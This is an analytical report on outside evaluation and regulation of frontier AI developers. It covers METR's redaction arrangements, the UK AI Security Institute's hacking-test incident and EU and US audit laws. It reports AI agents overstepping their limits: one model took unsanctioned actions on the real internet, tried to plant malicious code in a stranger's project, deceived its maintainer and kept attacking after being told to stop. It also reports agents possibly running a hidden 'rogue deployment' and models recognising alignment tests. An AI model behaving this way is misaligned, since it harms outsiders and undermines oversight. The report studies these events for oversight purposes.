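Earlier in the year, METR had already tried giving companies less control over a report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including full reasoning traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.

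METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring, but METR expected them to get better at this within months.

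The companies could still keep unfavorable information from the public. Any of them could have withdrawn before approving the facts about itself, and the public would not have known. For example, a fifth company could have joined, disliked its private report and left. METR also noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without a note.

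METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out claims you can't defend is good practice, but the lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, because an official or customer might reasonably want to know which company monitors its agents worst.

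### The study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment looked at how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR began on 12 August, a month before the two companies' pledges, so the study only partly tested the new access. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

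According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The work took 11 weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

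Readers got these conclusions without most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say that Anthropic had redacted material.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore lose more by relying on METR's summary than they would if the evidence pointed clearly one way. A second outside opinion is especially useful when even people who have seen the evidence are unsure what it means, but other researchers can't form one without seeing it.

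No public evidence links either METR exercise to a change in a particular model or release, so for now both belong at the bottom of the outcome scale.

### METR's proposal on redactions

METR had set out its approach to redactions on 14 October, as part of a wider proposal for informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. METR wants developers to work with it to produce and share evidence on questions such as whether training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment. A developer won't share that kind of evidence if METR can publish all of it, so METR proposed a compromise, which it used in the November assessment:

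- The developer may redact any non-public information.
- METR may say whether the developer used that right.
- METR may say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

In November, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review would check only for confidential information, and METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

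Disclosing redactions also gives a company some reason to redact sparingly, because people notice them. Bot Mutiny mentioned the November redactions in its headline. But a reader who learns that important evidence is missing still can't tell whether it would have changed their mind. METR found that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Under its agreement, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions there. The committee can delay a release, so this agreement comes closer than the others to giving an evaluator influence. However, the published terms do not require the committee to act on a finding or even reply to it.

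### The case for trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Anthropic argues that some of it could help malicious actors, while other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. There is also a safety argument, because publishing methods that speed up AI research would help every other developer move faster. METR, which would benefit from being able to publish more, called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for intellectual property.

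Redaction rights probably also let evaluators see more. If an evaluator could publish anything it found, the company's lawyers would want to withhold most of the interesting records.

A fact can be both confidential and embarrassing, such as a gap in a monitoring system that is useful to an attacker and also makes the company look careless. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. That is the right rule, but it is hard to enforce when the company decides what counts as confidential. An independent referee could read a disputed passage in private and decide whether publishing it would do harm.

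### Whether access produces evidence

Working inside Anthropic is not enough for evaluators to determine whether Claude is safe. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Evaluators can have the right records and still miss the problem. One AI agent produced plain examples of sabotage in its own test conversations and overlooked them. Companies may also cite the presence of evaluators as reassurance before those evaluators have found out anything.

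Anthropic responds that evaluators will share evidence and reasoned conclusions, which will narrow the gap between what outsiders and the company understand. METR's November work gives this some support. After seeing private data, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for the pace of AI progress, a judgement it could not have reached from tests of a finished model alone. The objection is a good reason to judge embedded evaluators by what they publish rather than to exclude them.

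Repeatability is harder to achieve, because researchers without access to OpenAI can't redo Apollo's work, though another embedded evaluator could. Apollo and METR are both due to examine how OpenAI trains its models, so OpenAI could let each check a sample of the other's findings.

### Whether embedding invites capture

An evaluator who spends months in a company's office gets to know its staff, may start to see problems the way they do, and probably wants to be invited back. One reader commented under METR's May report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. It can fairly screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a company could also use such a power to avoid a difficult critic.

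So far, the evaluators at OpenAI have not behaved as if the company had captured them. Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI less than three weeks after announcing the pilot, and Transluce contradicted the phrase "employee-like" before it had started. The companies can also limit the danger of capture. OpenAI's protocols include sections on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and money from a common fund would remove the financial pressure on evaluators.

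Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not finalised the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report on OpenAI while negotiating access for the next assessment, and its wish for more access could put pressure on what it writes. OpenAI could reduce that pressure by fixing the terms of the second assessment before it reads the first report.

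## The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has public money and strong technical staff, but companies choose whether to show it their unreleased models. In August 2026, the institute reported that an Anthropic model had targeted real people during one of its tests. A month later, Anthropic released a successor without letting the institute test it first, and it emerged that the US government helped decide who could see new models.

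### Mandate and access

The British government set up the institute in 2023 to give governments evidence about what the most advanced models can do. The institute does not license or certify models. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the science was too young for an outside tester to declare a model safe, but a tester could check companies' safety claims and suggest improvements. The institute described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg calls the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

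The institute gets little time with unreleased models. It wrote that its quickest automated tests take a few days, while its most thorough tests, which involve outside experts and sometimes trials with human users, can take several weeks. It had three working days for its sabotage tests on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Companies do give the institute more than an ordinary customer gets. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The institute can also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to see what a model attempts without them.

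### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In each run, an AI agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. The institute's *Incident Report* attributes 17 to Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

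Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, but that figure is a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. The institute had turned off the hacking filters and given the agents internet access. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and reused what an earlier agent had left online.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it claimed that the model was roughly as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.8 and better aligned than other developers' models. It also warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The incident was a severe example of this already disclosed fault, so it did not by itself refute the alignment claim.

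The institute admitted serious mistakes. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and the security team noticed the problem only on 28 July, when unusual data left the system. In some runs, faulty instructions also ruled out the intended solution. This may have pushed the agents towards worse ideas, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved with correct instructions.

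### The models withheld in September

The institute published its report on 4 August. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting the institute test it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the decision caused concern at the institute and elsewhere in the British government. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

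On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and both companies declined to comment.

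The reasons on record are therefore the US government's. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed theirs. The official also said the US had applied this policy to every new frontier model. Yet AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) records that the institute tested the model before its public release that same month. This is consistent with the official's claim if American testers went first.

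The evidence suggests that Anthropic was not punishing the institute for its August report, despite the timing. The White House's request also covered OpenAI, and Anthropic kept investigating the incident with the institute. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story reprinted by ChinaTechNews, reports that before the incident, American officials had already begun deciding who could use new models. But a White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases.

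On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and companies could again give the institute early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). By 23 October, the institute had published results from 300 runs each of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. It later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. The interruption was short, but the institute missed the weeks before Mythos 5.1's release, when a finding could most easily have changed the model.

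### Two analyses of the same incident

The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident on 23 October. The institute had run the test, so this time it held the evidence and Anthropic needed access. The two agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted versions. The institute is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

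Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at the institute, restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work just before the attack. They added up to 16 details indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 details, the model still attacked in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

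Anthropic's replays had similar results. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of cases when restarted from the middle of the attack or later. In a separate test with added evidence that its targets were real, it stopped in 5% of cases.

The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared. The institute had a reason to blame the model because it had designed a flawed test, and Anthropic had a reason to blame the test. Their agreement is therefore more convincing than either analysis alone, although the teams discussed their findings as they worked.

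Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
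| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These figures challenge Anthropic's alignment claim more strongly than the incident itself does. In this setting, Mythos 5 was much worse than Opus 4.8 and worse than all three OpenAI models. The gap with Opus 4.8 may be exaggerated, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs. Anthropic's claim also covered many kinds of behaviour, so it could hold on average and still be badly wrong about long, difficult hacking tasks.

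A low rate isn't always a sign of good aims. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but mostly because it ran into practical obstacles, and a more capable model might have got past them. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. It might act differently on a real network.

The two organisations disagree about why Anthropic's newer models did much better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute replies that the newer models also suspected an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

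The institute's caution seems right for now, because its results fit both explanations. Researchers could learn more by suppressing the newer models' recognition of tests and rerunning the exercises, or by checking what changed in training. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they lacked the information about training they needed to explain the results confidently. Anthropic has that information, but it also has an interest in the answer.

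### What the findings changed

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its testing around 1 October.

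Anthropic announced its own response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The response also covered three incidents that Anthropic had found itself, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. For those incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access for eight weeks, including to employees, who may share confidential information. The case probably belongs at the third level of the outcome scale, but the institute shares the credit with Anthropic's investigators. The finding came too late to affect the release of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed in June.

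GPT-6 Astra is a better test of the institute's influence, because the institute examined that model before its public release. It found that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than its predecessors, and OpenAI still released it. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since the institute had tested the model without its usual filters and the model seemed to recognize that it was in a simulation. The institute published its finding on 28 September, about three weeks after the release. On the same day, it was reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it overstepped its instructions, but OpenAI credited its own researchers. OpenAI has no documented response to the institute's finding on GPT-6 Astra.

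The institute has had more success with safeguards against misuse. By late May 2026, its testers had got past the protections on OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time, after about six hours of work, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic reported that an attack devised by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than just block the attack. The public record of such fixes comes mainly from the companies and the institute, and both have reason to present the partnership as useful. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes helping developers as one of its two purposes.

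Companies act more readily on this kind of finding, probably because a tester can show them a prompt that defeats a filter, and both can check whether the prompt still works after the repair. A finding about a model's aims leaves more room for argument, and fixing the problem may mean retraining the model.

### The American counterpart

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models by voluntary agreement, and it worked with the institute on both companies' safeguards in 2025. By late 2026, the main difference between the two bodies was which government each belonged to. The US government could ask American companies to withhold a model from the British, and Anthropic appears to have complied with such a request, so Britain had to wait for the US government to change its position.

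That leverage does not make CAISI more effective at challenging alignment claims. The request came from a different office, and its stated purpose was to protect American computer systems. In September the US government used its leverage to reduce the number of testers, though a government could also use such leverage to make a company answer a tester's doubts about a model's aims.

### Expertise without a right of access

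The institute meets the independence condition better than an evaluator that a company pays. It published a damaging report about Anthropic's model while relying on Anthropic for access to the next model. But diplomatic pressure can affect a state body, and the institute's good relationship with the companies did not protect it when the US government intervened.

A tester that goes without access to new models for long also becomes less competent, because it ends up designing exercises for old ones. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack. By December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest exercise the institute had ever built, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

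Keeping the arrangement voluntary may give the institute more access. Companies have let it switch off filters and read full reasoning traces, and a company under legal compulsion might hand over only what the law listed. But an informal agreement is least reliable when someone powerful objects, which is also when an outside check may matter most. A law could set a minimum level of access and a deadline for replying to findings, while leaving companies free to offer more. British law would still have limited reach over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to organisations in the United States.

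## Laws that give auditors and regulators power over a release

The UK AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. A law can remove that choice. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models. These laws make developers publish safety documents, but few give an outsider the right to check the model. Only the EU's law lets a regulator take a model off the market.

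The US laws centre on a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Under Illinois law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control.

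### The rules side by side

| Law | Who is reviewed | By whom | Access | Who pays | After a bad finding | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents and the model | Taxpayers | Fines, required fixes, restriction or recall | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | Outside evaluators | Adequate for the tests | Developer | The Commission can use its powers under the Act | Published July 2025 |
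| California SB 53 | Nobody | No outside review | None | Nobody | Fines for breaking other duties | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody has to be | Bodies the state designates | By agreement | Unclear | Unclear | Designation by 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No outside review | None | Nobody | Fines for breaking other duties | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | An auditor the developer hires | Unredacted records, under security rules | Developer | Published summary; possible fines | Audits from January 2028 |
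| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The biggest developers | Licensed bodies, plus a yearly compliance auditor | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Developer hires them | Written reply; emergency order if the risk is imminent | Not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Models and company practices | Developer may pay | Commerce can ask a court to block the model | Not enacted |

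### Europe's powers and their first use

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The code's list of systemic risks includes loss of control, which it links to misalignment and deception, so outside evaluators should test for some of the behaviour that a developer rules out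 when it claims a model is aligned.

The rule has two large exceptions. A signatory can skip outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few qualified evaluators. The developer also chooses the evaluator, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

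The Commission's AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, a commissioner disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that these concerned the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The office asked about security, monitoring and external evaluation after finding the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient.

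Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because its duties apply to models on the EU market, while OpenAI's agents escaped from a test inside the company. If the Act does not cover internal testing and use, the Commission would have to wait to act until a misaligned model went on sale, even though the model could do serious harm before then.

A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far, its only publicly known steps against these developers have been requests for information.

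The EU's model evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, so although the unit is small, it could run several studies of that size at once if it had people with METR's skills. But it also has to cover other developers and other risks.

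### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to let an outsider check any of this. New York's RAISE Act now does much the same. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Only the state attorney general can enforce the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

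In September 2026, California took a different approach to outside review with SB 813, which lets a state agency designate independent verification organizations to check AI systems against set criteria. These organizations must show expertise, independence and documented methods, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that no developer has to use one. Connecticut's pilot scheme is also voluntary, but companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. That might persuade a company confident of passing to volunteer, but probably not one with something to hide.

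Of these states, only Illinois requires outside review. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the yearly audits begin in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In the state Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer pays for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the result.

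These rules prevent a developer from directly buying a favorable verdict, but not from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. Unlike Gujarat's old system, the bill does not even require developers to rotate auditors.

The auditor has better access and can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The copy that state officials receive is also redacted, so they may have trouble telling whether the developer has hidden something important.

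An unfavorable audit does not stop a release. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The higher figure is 0.6% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for the audit rule. Developers may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

### Auditing compliance and testing an alignment claim

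An Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed the law and its own framework, not whether its model has harmful aims. Suppose a framework promises 1,000 sabotage tests before each release, with an executive reviewing the results. An auditor can count the tests in the logs, find the executive's signature and pass the company. The company would pass even if the model recognised every test as a test, which would make the results weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Another company with a well-behaved model could fail because someone skipped the last 50 tests.

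Anthropic's survey of 16 employees illustrates the difference between checking compliance and challenging a conclusion. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that the survey took place, and might have caught the miscounted answer. But the auditor would have had no duty to raise METR's more serious objection, which was that the survey could not support Anthropic's conclusion whatever the employees answered.

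Compliance audits are still useful because many alignment claims rest partly on safeguards. If OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor its newest models during tests, an auditor with access to the records could have found the gap that two employees reported before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI would then have had to publish a summary of the findings.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, or to keep their promises as vague as many already are. The Illinois bill also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legislators can limit this problem by setting minimum standards for frameworks.

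None of the three state laws requires an outsider to test whether an alignment claim is true. The EU code comes closest, because it requires signatories to have outsiders evaluate models for risks that include loss of control. But the evaluators test for dangerous behaviour and abilities, and a developer can make a broader claim about its model's aims than those tests support.

The Illinois bill forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 has a similar rule. An attorney general could use such a rule against a company that called a model safe while hiding evidence that it wasn't. The Illinois rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that honestly misjudges its model's aims would therefore probably not be fined, even though its claim is false and the model is as dangerous as it would be if the developer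 had lied.

### Two governments that took models offline

Regulators have forced changes to AI systems already in use, but on grounds other than alignment. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

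The Garante then told OpenAI what it had to change, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding a fuller privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. The Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. If the ChatGPT case had concerned an alignment claim, it would belong at the top of the outcome scale, because a regulator interrupted a service and got several changes within a month.

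Italy's Garante could act against ChatGPT because the EU's data protection law lets a national authority temporarily ban a company from processing personal data without first persuading a court. The law also makes the company responsible for showing that it complies. The Garante did not have to prove that ChatGPT had injured anyone, or understand how the model worked.

The closest recent equivalent is a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to disable both models on 12 June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, and that Anthropic shut out every customer to be sure of complying. By late July, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5, so the ban on foreign access had at least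 loosened.

According to Anthropic, the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards against misuse. The company replied that the flaws were minor and that other models shared them. The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the order's likely legal basis as a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence.

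It is doubtful that this power extends to the use of AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the move an unprecedented use of export law. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that Commerce may have been targeting foreigners' possible future access, which its own export bureau has said does not count as releasing technology.

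The two orders show that a government can stop a model quickly when the law lets it act first and defend the order later. Neither power is well suited to alignment. The Garante could see from OpenAI's website that the privacy notice was inadequate, and could check later that OpenAI had fixed it. Nobody can inspect a model's aims this way, and no law in either case required a model to be aligned. Blocking customers in one country also doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally.

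Legislators could copy the requirement in data protection law that companies show they comply. For instance, they could require a developer to have a recent outside evaluation, and let a regulator suspend a release until the developer had one. A regulator could check for an evaluation about as easily as for a privacy notice. But the rule would guarantee only that someone had done an evaluation, so the regulator would also need people able to judge its quality.

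### The FRONTIER Act

The strongest federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give that judgement to licensed experts. The bill is by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and its other leading sponsor is Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026.

Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization. It would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only the developer's staff use.

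1. At least every six months, the reviewer sends a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the reviewer what it will do about any recommendations.
3. The reviewer has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. The developer sends Commerce a summary, with the reviewer's opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report.

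This would fix several weaknesses in METR's arrangements with developers. A developer could not veto a report that Commerce had already received, and Commerce could read the full text and overrule excessive redactions. Commerce could also order another assessment to reproduce the findings, which resembles the re-checks in Gujarat. A reviewer could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

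A reviewer would often have to examine alignment, although the bill does not mention it. If a developer argues that a model's risk is acceptable because the model has no harmful aims, the reviewer has to decide whether the evidence supports that. If the developer relies on monitoring instead, the reviewer could approve the safeguards without determining the model's aims.

The standard is also looser than it sounds, because it treats risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass despite a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Developers can easily produce large estimates of the benefits, and the probability of disaster is what is in dispute.

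Reviewers would not have to approve each model before release. OpenAI published safety reports on three new models or groups of models between early September and mid-November 2026, so several releases could fall between two regular assessments. A reviewer would have to send an extra report within seven days of deciding that new abilities had made an earlier approval invalid, but customers may already be using the model by then.

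The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use, but only for an "imminent" catastrophic risk. The reviewer would have 72 hours to refer such a risk to the secretary. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order, which could be renewed on a new finding, up to 90. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

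Some in the industry think the plan goes too far. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft. Scott Franklin, a congressman who supports the bill, replies in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill targets only the handful of companies building the most powerful models. His reply addresses concerns about start-ups better than concerns about cost and delay at the large companies.

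A stronger objection for safety advocates is that the bill would override state rules on the same subjects, including Illinois's audits. Giving up those rules is a reasonable trade if Congress passes the strong version and Commerce enforces it. But Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules, and once the first suitable reviewer was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, a developer might not need to hire a reviewer until mid-2028 or later.

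Congress may also pass a different bill first. In September, Semafor described a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would do little to test alignment claims.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Both require outside evaluation, but under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, which is roughly what happened in Gujarat.

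Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and be large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. To block the model, Commerce would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluator.

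The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. Hashim did say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

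Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a long reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that halting a model is a substantial power that needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that the government never does. The damage threshold came from California law, and Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it. He said Anthropic would also revise the section on state laws to preserve the states' role in setting standards for evaluators.

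The worry about abuse is reasonable. Four months earlier, an unpublished government order that relied on a doubtful reading of export law had led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every customer. Mowshowitz takes that risk seriously, but argues that a government facing irreversible harm must be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. A formal power with quick court review would also be better than the improvised one the government has already used.

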